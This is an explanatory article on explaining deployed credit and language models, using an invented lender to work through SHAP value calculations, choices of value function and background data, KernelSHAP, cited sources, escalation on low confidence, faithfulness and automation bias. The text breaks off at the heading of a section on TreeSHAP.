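# Explaining deployed models: SHAP values, cited sources, and escalation to people on low confidence

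## What it means to explain a model in use

Explainability is the extent to which a person can understand why an AI model produced a particular output. It matters most once an organisation has deployed a model, because the output then determines things like whether a customer gets a loan or what they are told about its terms. Organisations often rely on three techniques. SHAP divides a model's score among its inputs. With citation, a language model answers from documents and points to the passages its answer is based on. Escalation passes a case to a person when the model's confidence is low.

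In finance, such methods are now routine. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 81% of firms using AI had some explainability method and 64% used SHAP. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a partial understanding of it.

### An invented lender

Take an invented lender that makes personal loans. It runs a credit-risk model, a language-model assistant and a queue of cases for human review.

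The credit-risk model is a tabular model, meaning that its input is a row of named features, such as income, existing debt and missed payments in the past two years. Its output is the probability that the applicant will default. The lender's analysts fitted the model to past loans with known outcomes rather than writing its rules themselves. They used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. Each tree checks conditions such as whether the applicant has missed more than one payment or has debt above half of income. A single tree is easy to follow, but the sum of hundreds is not. Gradient boosting is a common choice. It made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported to the Bank of England, more than any other type of model, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025)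 reports that 13 banks in a European Central Bank sample relied mainly on decision-tree models for credit scoring.

The lender's staff and customers ask the assistant about lending policy. It runs on a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues explain in *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, the model computes probabilities for the next token and a random draw picks among the likely candidates, so the same question can get two different answers. Software fetches passages from the policy manual and adds them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, and the answer cites them. Nobody wrote this model's rules either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large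 language model* (2025) that language models learn their own strategies in training and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

The queue depends on a confidence score, a number that indicates how likely a system's output is to be correct. If the credit model puts the chance of default at 3%, its confidence that the applicant will repay is 0.97. The lender acts automatically on any prediction with a confidence of 0.80 or more, so it approves applicants whose default probability is 20% or less, refuses those at 80% or more, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Questions that the assistant answers with low confidence go to the same queue.

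The 13 banks in ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reported that people make credit decisions with a model's support, except on some small retail loans. None reported using generative AI to score credit, and they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons.

### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 24% probability of default. Its confidence in repayment is then 76%, just below the threshold, so the file goes to a reviewer. The reviewer looks at the score, checks a point of policy with the assistant, and turns the loan down. People use the word "explanation" for the answers to at least four different questions about this case.

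SHAP addresses why the model gave an applicant a score of 24% by assigning each feature its average marginal contribution to the score, over all orders in which the features could enter. The contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. If the average is 8%, the contributions might be +10 percentage points for missed payments, +8 for debt and −2 for income, so the score is 8 + 10 + 8 − 2 = 24%.

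The reviewer asked the assistant whether missed payments during an illness count against an applicant. The assistant answered that they do unless the applicant has a doctor's letter, and cited a paragraph of the manual. The reviewer can read that paragraph and judge whether it supports the answer. But the citation doesn't show how the model got from the paragraph to the answer, or whether it used the paragraph at all.

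The applicant probably cares most about what would have to change for the outcome to be different, and none of the three techniques answers that directly. The +8 for debt does not show the level of debt at which the loan would have been approved. To find that level, the lender needs a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change to the input that would flip the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved had the applicant's average debt been 15% lower. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with people who work on AI products, one participant described a tool that attributed a garment's poor sales forecast to its boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, which the tool could not show.

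Escalation addresses only whether anyone should rely on the output, and gives no reason for that output. If the confidence score is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed accuracy, about one in four predictions scored at 0.76 will be wrong. The lender has decided not to rely on such predictions alone. In guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors similarly advises insurers to make sure that a system fails safely or escalates to a person when it cannot provide enough confidence under new or unexpected conditions.

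*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on the social sciences, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. By that standard, escalating to a person is not an explanation. A citation may not be one either, because it gives the reader a reason to believe the answer rather than the reason the model gave it.

### Who is asking

The applicant wants to know what to do next, or whether to contest the refusal. The reviewer needs to judge whether the score is wrong in this case. A developer looks for things the model should never have learned, and an auditor checks whether the lender treats groups of applicants lawfully across all its lending. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, groups explanation needs by role in much the same way.

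These needs differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the breakdown of the 24%. A global explanation describes the whole model ("missed payments weigh most, then debt"). A global explanation is of little use to the applicant because it may not hold for their case, and an auditor would learn almost nothing about discrimination from a single breakdown. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore assign global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers.

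*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that local explanations went mainly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, and that organisations seldom showed them to end users. *Information That Matters* (2024) judged that explanations still rarely met the needs of the people whom decisions affect. A single document for everyone is unlikely to fix this because, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out, the formal documentation that auditors and regulators may demand can conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

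### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

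In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), researchers used records of 20,000 candidates for the American bar exam to build a model that predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because of imbalances in the exam results, it was right 93.7% of the time. The researchers then wrote explanations that presented all the features in the data, including academic results, as though the model had considered them, when it had used only race and gender. The explanations gave a false impression of the model even though the data in them were correct. As the title reports, this kind of material led to unjustified support for the model.

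The same danger arises when language models explain themselves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours explanations that sound right. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that the reasoning a model writes before answering can omit factors that affected the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor, they argue, do better decisions by users prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

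So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, with proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. In one common proxy, erasure, they remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. If the lender's breakdown ranks missed payments highest, but the score stays at 24% without them, the breakdown looks suspect. This test assumes that each part of the input contributes independently, which is questionable for debt and income. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and range of inputs.

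### Automation bias

A reviewer may not catch the errors that a bad explanation lets through, because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this bias leads people to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on wrong advice. They may miss signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own, and a general liking for mental shortcuts strongly predicts both. At the lender, the applicant's file might hold a letter from a bank admitting that two of the missed payments were its own mistake. A reviewer who sees 24%, and +10 for missed payments, may never consider the letter.

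The strength of automation bias depends a good deal on the reviewer and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent when domain experts worked on tasks like their own, which is fairly encouraging for a lender with trained staff. But most of the studies that found the bias involved predicting an outcome, as lenders do when they predict default, and the difficulty of such tasks may strengthen the bias.

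*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, warns that people may over-rely on a system's suggestions even when it is meant only as decision support. ECB Banking Supervision found that banks interpreted "human in the loop" in varied ways, and that in some cases the human only explained the credit decision to customers who asked.

### Models that people can read directly

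SHAP is a post hoc technique, meaning that it explains a model that already exists. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should do this wherever the stakes are high.

Part of Rudin's argument is that any separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones. An explanation can also reproduce the predictions and still name the wrong features. For example, most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but do not use race explicitly. Both features correlate with race in Rudin's datasets, so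 an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well while misdescribing the model.

Rudin also argues on empirical grounds that complex models seldom beat simple ones by much on structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the models and then fixing the data improved the results significantly. She also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Long questionnaires are also prone to data entry errors. If clerks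 mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

An algorithm found those three rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin concedes that such searches are computationally hard, that readable models take expertise to build, and that vendors profit from keeping models secret. She floats a rule that no one may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well, and she names credit scoring as a possible target. A milder version would oblige organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

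The usual reply is right that boosted trees and language models are in use anyway and that people need some account of them. In the Bank of England survey, gradient boosting made up 32% of uses, and transformers, the type of model behind today's language models, made up another 10%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues go further and suggest that regulators may have to accept limited explainability in exchange for better performance, given adequate safeguards.

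The reply is strong for the lender's assistant, because Rudin's strongest evidence concerns structured data and no short list of rules will answer free-text questions about a policy manual. It is much weaker for the credit model, because the popularity of boosted trees is no evidence that a particular lender needs them. The lender could fit a readable model to the same loans and compare the errors. If the gap were small, Rudin's argument would be stronger than the reply. The lender would still need to check that the simpler model was in fact readable. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. They note that researchers once considered attention weights, which show how heavily a language model draws on each word, readable in this sense, until later work cast doubt on it.

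The hypothetical lender has not made this comparison and still uses boosted trees, so it needs a separate calculation to give reasons for a score.

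## How a Shapley value divides a prediction among its features

SHAP is the usual choice for that calculation. It applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the method and claimed that it is the only way of splitting a prediction into a sum that has a certain short list of desirable properties. The claim is correct with one small change, but it applies only once someone has decided what the model's output would be if some features were missing. That decision can change the reasons the lender gives.

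### Shapley's game

In a cooperative game, a function v gives the payoff v(S) that each group of players S could earn without the others. If all n players cooperate, they need a way to share the total. They can't each take what they would earn alone, because those amounts rarely add up to the total. Shapley's solution, as Aas, Jullum and Løland explain in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), is to imagine the players joining one at a time and credit each with the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so each player's share is the average over every possible order.

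For player j, this comes to

φ_j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_j (phi) is player j's Shapley value. The sum Σ runs over every group S that does not contain j, including the empty group. |S| is the number of players in S, and S ∪ {j} is that group plus j, so the second bracket is j's marginal contribution to the group. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before j, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the players before j and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after.

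When we use Shapley values to explain a prediction, the features take the place of the players. The value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when we know only the features in S. This is the average prediction when S is empty and the prediction itself when S contains all the features.

### One loan, worked in full

Suppose someone applies for one of the lender's riskier loans, on which the average score is 20%, and the model puts their risk of default at 46%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose too that the model has only three features: the debt ratio (D), missed payments (M) and income (I). The value function gives these expected risks:

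| none | D | M | I | D, M | D, I | M, I | D, M, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Three features can join in six orders. In the order D, M, I, the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.30 when the debt ratio joins, rises to 0.57 with missed payments, and falls to 0.46 with income. The contributions are +0.10, +0.27 and −0.11. Contributions in the other five orders are calculated the same way.

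| Order | D | M | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, I | +0.10 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| D, I, M | +0.10 | +0.22 | −0.06 |
| M, D, I | +0.22 | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| M, I, D | +0.17 | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| I, D, M | +0.08 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| I, M, D | +0.17 | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +0.14 | +0.19 | −0.07 |

The formula gives the same result with fewer steps, because it groups orders that share the same marginal contribution. The debt ratio joins first in two of the six orders and last in two, so those contributions get a weight of 1/3 each. It joins after missed payments alone in one order and after income alone in another, so each of those gets 1/6:

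φ_D = 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.22 + 1/6 × 0.08 + 1/3 × 0.17 = 0.14

The three SHAP values add up to 0.26, which is 0.46 − 0.20.

The debt ratio's SHAP value of +0.14 is the average of its contributions across the orders in the table, none of which gives exactly 0.14. It is not the amount by which the risk would fall without the debt. Knowing the other two features but not the debt ratio gives an expected risk of 0.29, which is 17 points below 0.46. The contributions vary because the features interact. Debt raises the expected risk by 10 points on its own and by 22 points once missed payments are known, and income lowers it by more when the risk is higher.

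### Why this division and no other

Shapley values are the only values that have all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average. Symmetry means that two features that contribute the same amount to every group get the same value. The null player property means that a player that contributes nothing to any group (also called a "dummy") gets zero. Additivity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values in those two.

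Because Shapley values are additive, software can explain each tree in a boosted model separately and add up the results, provided it works on the scale on which the trees' outputs are summed. For a model that predicts loan default, that scale is usually the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rather than the probability p. According to Aas and colleagues, contributions to a probability are easier to read, but some of them can add up to an impossible value. For example, if the average risk is 5%, an income contribution of −7 percentage points would by itself give a probability of −2%. Log odds avoid this problem, but few applicants would understand them.

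Splitting the loan's prediction into surpluses, one for each group of features, helps show why the four properties leave only one possible division. A group's surplus is the amount it adds to the average beyond the surpluses of the smaller groups inside it. The debt ratio alone has a surplus of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, missed payments have 0.15, and income has −0.04. Debt and missed payments together raise the risk by 0.37, and their separate surpluses account for 0.25 of that, so the pair has a surplus of 0.12. Calculated the same way, the surplus is −0.02 for debt and income, −0.02 for missed payments and income, and −0.03 for all three together.

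We can treat each surplus as a small game whose payoff is that surplus if the whole group is present and zero otherwise. In the 0.12 game, income is a null player and gets nothing. The debt ratio and missed payments are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to 0.12, so each gets 0.06. By additivity, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the small games. For the debt ratio that is 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.14, as before. These properties determine every share, and the same argument works for every game because a payoff function breaks up into surpluses in exactly one way.

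Lundberg and Lee use three properties instead. Local accuracy is efficiency applied to predictions. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input get zero. Every column in the lender's rows has a value, so this property has no effect there. It differs from the null-player property, which concerns a feature that is present but makes no difference. The third property, consistency, replaces both the null-player property and additivity. If the lender switches to a model in which missed payments contribute at least as much to every group of features as before, the SHAP value for missed payments must not go down.

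Consistency implies that a feature's SHAP value depends only on its own marginal contributions. If missed payments make exactly the same marginal contributions under two models, each model's contributions are at least as large as the other's, so neither SHAP value can be lower and the two must be equal. A proof can therefore delete the surplus of any group that lacks missed payments without changing the SHAP value of missed payments. Repeating this for each feature determines every value except those of features that belong to all the remaining groups. By symmetry and efficiency, those features share the rest equally.

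That last step needs symmetry. Lundberg and Lee rely on a theorem that Peyton Young proved in 1985, and they say its symmetry condition is redundant because consistency implies it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample and repairs the theorem by adding symmetry back. Without symmetry, the lender could always use the order D, M, I, which would give this applicant +0.10, +0.27 and −0.11. Those values add up correctly, and a feature's value would never fall when its contributions rose, but the split would depend on an arbitrary order. Lundberg and Lee's theorem also misprints the weights (for the full set of features, the weight includes the undefined factorial of −1), so anyone implementing SHAP should use the formula above.

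### Filling in the missing features

The credit model can't produce most of the eight expected risks directly, because it needs a value in every column. To get v(D), which uses only the debt ratio, the software has to fill in the columns for missed payments and income, and there are three main ways to do it.

With a fixed baseline, the missing values come from one reference row, such as a typical approved applicant. If x is the applicant's row and b is the baseline row, then

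v(S) = f(x for the features in S, b for the rest).

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, propose this version, which they call Baseline Shapley.

The marginal choice, which many papers call interventional, uses many reference rows, the background data. The software copies the applicant's debt ratio into every background row, leaves the other columns alone, scores the altered rows and averages the scores:

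v(S) = average over background rows b of f(x for the features in S, b for the rest).

The conditional choice, also called observational, averages over people who resemble the applicant on the features in S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have the applicant's values ].

E stands for the expected value and X for a random applicant. To get the conditional v(D), the lender would average the scores of people with the same debt ratio as this applicant, using those people's own incomes and missed payments. If high debt tends to go with missed payments, only the conditional v(D) reflects that. The conditional and marginal v(D) are equal when the features are independent.

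A small example shows how much they can differ. The model outputs its first input, f = x1, and ignores the second feature in the data, x2. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain has x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.

| Value function | v(none) | v(x1) | v(x2) | v(both) | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
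| Fixed baseline at (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rows differ only in v(x2). Under the marginal choice, setting x2 = 1 leaves the average of x1 at 0. Under the conditional choice, the average of x1 given x2 = 1 is 0.8, so x2 contributes 0.8 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, an average of 0.4. x1 contributes 1 when it joins first and 0.2 when it joins second, an average of 0.6.

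The conditional result gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain why this does not break the null-player property. The property concerns players in the game v, not inputs to the model f, and under the conditional choice x2 does change v. Similarly, the uniqueness theorem singles out one division for each value function but does not help choose the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems too strong, since the theorem still settles how to divide the credit once the lender has chosen a value function, but it is a fair warning against citing the theorem as proof that a particular set of reasons is the correct one.

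### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because that function is hard to compute, they assumed that features were independent and approximated it with the marginal one. Some researchers later set out to improve the approximation, while others argued that the marginal function was the right one to use.

Janzing and colleagues take the second view, on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find one input's effect, you set it to a value and let the others vary as before. Observing that value would also change what you should expect of the correlated features. Setting the inputs in S gives the marginal value function, which is why people call it interventional.

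Features in real data are rarely independent, and Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring this can produce very wrong explanations. They wanted a better approximation to the conditional version. If v(S) stands for the best guess of the score from partial information, it should use everything that information implies, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. The marginal version also makes the model score some unrealistic rows. For example, copying an applicant's four missed payments into the row of someone who has never borrowed describes a person who could not exist. *RelShap* (2026) notes that the default version of Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, can create such rows because it breaks the dependence between the features it keeps and those it fills in. No training data determined how the model scores these rows.

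Aas and colleagues fitted a model of 50 boosted trees to bank-transaction data on 12,696 customers to predict mortgage default, and sorted the 28 features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under ordinary Kernel SHAP. They trust the conditional result, partly because the conditional approach did better in simulations. In one simulation with ten features, Kernel SHAP had an average error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method.

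But those errors are distances from the true conditional SHAP values, so a method that estimates marginal values was bound to do badly. Janzing and colleagues, in turn, experimented with linear models and found that marginal values came closer to each feature's true contribution, which they took to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, that product is the marginal SHAP value. Each side tested its method against its own definition, so the results show how well the software estimates a quantity but not whether the lender should want it.

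*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on what the explanation is for. Marginal values are true to the model because they credit only the inputs it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they share credit among features that carry the same information.

For the first purpose they took loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and trained a logistic regression to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking. This result was also nearly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model changes the log odds by exactly its marginal SHAP value. The experiment illustrates that changing an input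 the model doesn't use will not change its score, but it doesn't show that applicants could make the changes tested here, or make them one at a time. A pay rise, for instance, raises income and lowers the debt ratio together.

In their second test, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because a gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through genes correlated with it. This would help a researcher looking for genes to test in the laboratory. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features, also dealt with much of the problem while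 keeping marginal values.

Conditional values might also help an auditor who suspects that a model is using proxies for a feature it isn't allowed to use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Body mass index still got conditional credit because it correlates with waist circumference and the other features. At the lender, conditional credit for postcode or sex would be a reason to look for proxies. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out that someone could easily mistake this credit for evidence that the model reads the column directly. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis can find proxies.

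Conditional values can also hide discrimination. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a hypothetical removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman. Nine in ten applicants are men, and all the good lifters happen to be men. A man who lifts well scores 1, which is 0.1 above the average of 0.9. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.05 of that difference to being male and 0.05 to lifting well, because knowing that someone lifts well is enough to infer that he is a man. Marginal SHAP attributes all 0.1 to being male, which makes it much more useful for checking this model for bias.

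For an applicant who wants reasons for a refusal, the marginal choice therefore seems the better default, because the model produced the score and the reasons should name inputs that it used. The objection about impossible rows is a good reason for the lender to check how many of its filled-in rows look plausible, but a weaker reason to give credit to unused features. Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If no other applicant shares this applicant's exact debt ratio, income or any other feature value, the only matching row is the applicant's own. Whichever feature joins first then gets all the credit, so every feature gets the same Shapley value after averaging, as Sundararajan and Najmi show. Software must avoid this by assuming a shape for the distribution or by including applicants who are only similar, and those choices also affect the Shapley values.

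Some researchers have looked for a compromise between the marginal and conditional distributions. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the marginal distribution for explaining a model and the conditional one for explaining the wider system that produces the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features affect which others. Its basic version gives the marginal values when a common cause explains the correlation between two features, and the conditional values when the two features influence each other. This method is attractive for features like income and debt, but the lender would first have to know the causal relationships.

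The dispute is still open. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, use the marginal value function by default, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. If a report gives "SHAP values" without naming the value function, the reader can't tell which of two quite different quantities it contains.

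### Choosing the background data

Choosing the marginal value function doesn't settle everything, since the lender still has to decide whose rows to use as the background. Suppose for a moment that it scored loans with a simple formula:

risk of default = 0.05 + 0.4 × debt ratio + 0.05 × missed payments.

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 and two missed payments has a risk of 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.33. For a linear formula like this one, the marginal SHAP value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. If the lender approves half of its applicants, three possible backgrounds might give the following results.

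| Background | Average debt ratio | Average missed payments | Average risk | SHAP value of debt ratio | SHAP value of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.28 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Approved applicants | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Refused applicants | 0.55 | 2.4 | 0.39 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

The applicant, the formula and the risk of 0.33 are the same in every row. With all applicants as the baseline, the SHAP values explain why this person is slightly riskier than usual. With approved applicants as the baseline, both values are far larger, because they explain why the person is so much riskier than the people who get loans. With refused applicants as the baseline, both are negative, because this person has less debt and fewer missed payments than most people the lender turns away. All three breakdowns are correct, but someone who has just been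 refused probably wants the comparison with approved applicants.

Merrick and Taly show that, for any model, marginal SHAP values are the average of many fixed-baseline explanations, one for each background row. Each explains why the applicant's score differs from that row's, so choosing the rows means choosing whom to compare the applicant with. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly describes ordinary SHAP as a set of answers to why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. It adds that the average may not be a natural comparison, because there may be no possible applicant with that score.

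The choice of background also affects what a minus sign means. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) gives an example in which a feature has a negative contribution against the whole training set, and so appears to protect the applicant from rejection. The sign shows only that the applicant's value compares well with the values in that background. A refused applicant who sees "debt ratio: −0.04" might reasonably conclude that their debt was fine, but in the table above the same debt ratio adds eight points relative to people who got the loan.

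Scoring thousands of background rows is slow, so analysts often use a sample or replace the rows with a few cluster centres that summarise them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that these two methods estimate different things. A random sample estimates the SHAP values for the full training data, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. Cluster centres change the comparison by defining a new background with its own SHAP values, which may differ from those for the full data however precisely the software computes them.

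## How SHAP values are computed in practice

Exact calculation becomes slow as features are added, whichever background rows the lender chooses. The loan example above had three features and eight feature sets. Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so a credit model with 30 features has 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. With 100 background rows, explaining one applicant using the marginal value function takes about 107 billion scores, or about 30 hours at a million scores a second. Software therefore has to use the structure of a particular type of model or estimate the SHAP values from a sample of the sets.

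### Which models allow exact values

SHAP values are easiest to compute for linear models. As in the background example above, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the background average. This works because the feature moves the average score by the same amount whichever features have already joined. The contributions start from the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the model's intercept as the starting point instead, which is right only if every feature averages zero. In the linear example above, adding +0.02 and +0.03 to the average of 0.28 gives the correct risk of 0.33, whereas adding them to the intercept of 0.05 would give 0.10.

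Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. This takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows as a power of the problem's size, for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. It is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, and even for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, if the output is a probability. A fast method for a #P-hard problem would also solve a large family of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

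Because features in loan data are not independent, the choice of value function matters a great deal. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that for sums of trees with a real dataset as the background, marginal values take polynomial time to compute while conditional values are NP-hard, so again nobody knows a fast method. They also show that the difficulty depends on whether the model outputs a number or a class. The lender can get exact values quickly for its model's score, but SHAP values for the label "approve" or "refuse" would be hard to compute even with a single baseline row.

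Exact SHAP values are hard to compute even for simplified neural networks. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) studies binarised networks, whose weights and signals take only two values, and finds that the problem stays NP-hard when the number of layers is fixed but can be solved in polynomial time when their width is fixed. All of these results concern the worst case as models grow, so they don't rule out a good estimate for a particular applicant.

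### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP works on any model because it only needs to query it. For each applicant, the software does the following:

1. It draws a sample of feature sets, such as {debt ratio, income}.
2. For each set S, it scores the filled-in background rows to get the marginal v(S), as described above.
3. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

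With 2,000 sets and 100 background rows, this takes 200,000 scores instead of 107 billion. If n is the number of features and |S| the number in the set, the weight of a set in the regression is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ].

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to equal the average prediction for the empty set and the applicant's score for the full set. In practice, the software imposes those two conditions directly.

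Among the remaining sets, the smallest and largest get the most weight. For 30 features, a set with one feature has a weight of 1/30, about 40 million times the weight of a set with 15. The 930 sets with one, two, 28 or 29 features carry about 40% of the total weight. This follows from Shapley's average over orders, in which a feature joins first as often as it joins sixteenth. Only one set can precede it when it joins first, but 77.6 million different sets can precede it when it joins sixteenth, so each of those sets counts for very little. Small and large sets are also easier to interpret, because they show what a feature adds on its own or what is lost without it.

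If the regression includes every set, it gives the exact SHAP values. With three features, the six sets between empty and full each have a weight of 1/3, and a regression on the expected risks from the earlier loan gives +0.14 for the debt ratio, +0.19 for missed payments and −0.07 for income, as before. These coefficients are exact even though the fitted values miss each of the six risks by three or four percentage points, because a linear regression can't represent interactions.

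Estimating the coefficients from a sample of sets introduces sampling error. The size of this error is easier to see in a simpler method, which draws random orders and averages each feature's contributions. In the earlier loan, the debt ratio's contributions across the six orders have a standard deviation of 0.05. The typical error after N random orders is 0.05/√N, so quadrupling the number of orders halves the error, from one percentage point after 25 orders to half a point after 100. If the lender drew one order, it would rank the debt ratio above missed payments half the time, although missed payments have the larger SHAP value. Lundberg and Lee report that KernelSHAP needs fewer model queries than averaging over random orders for similar accuracy, because it estimates all the values together.

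Sampling the background rows adds a second error, which also shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rows. Neither error shows up in the total, because KernelSHAP forces its values to add up to the right score however few sets it draws. A better check is to run KernelSHAP several times with different random draws and see whether the main reasons change.

### TreeSHAP

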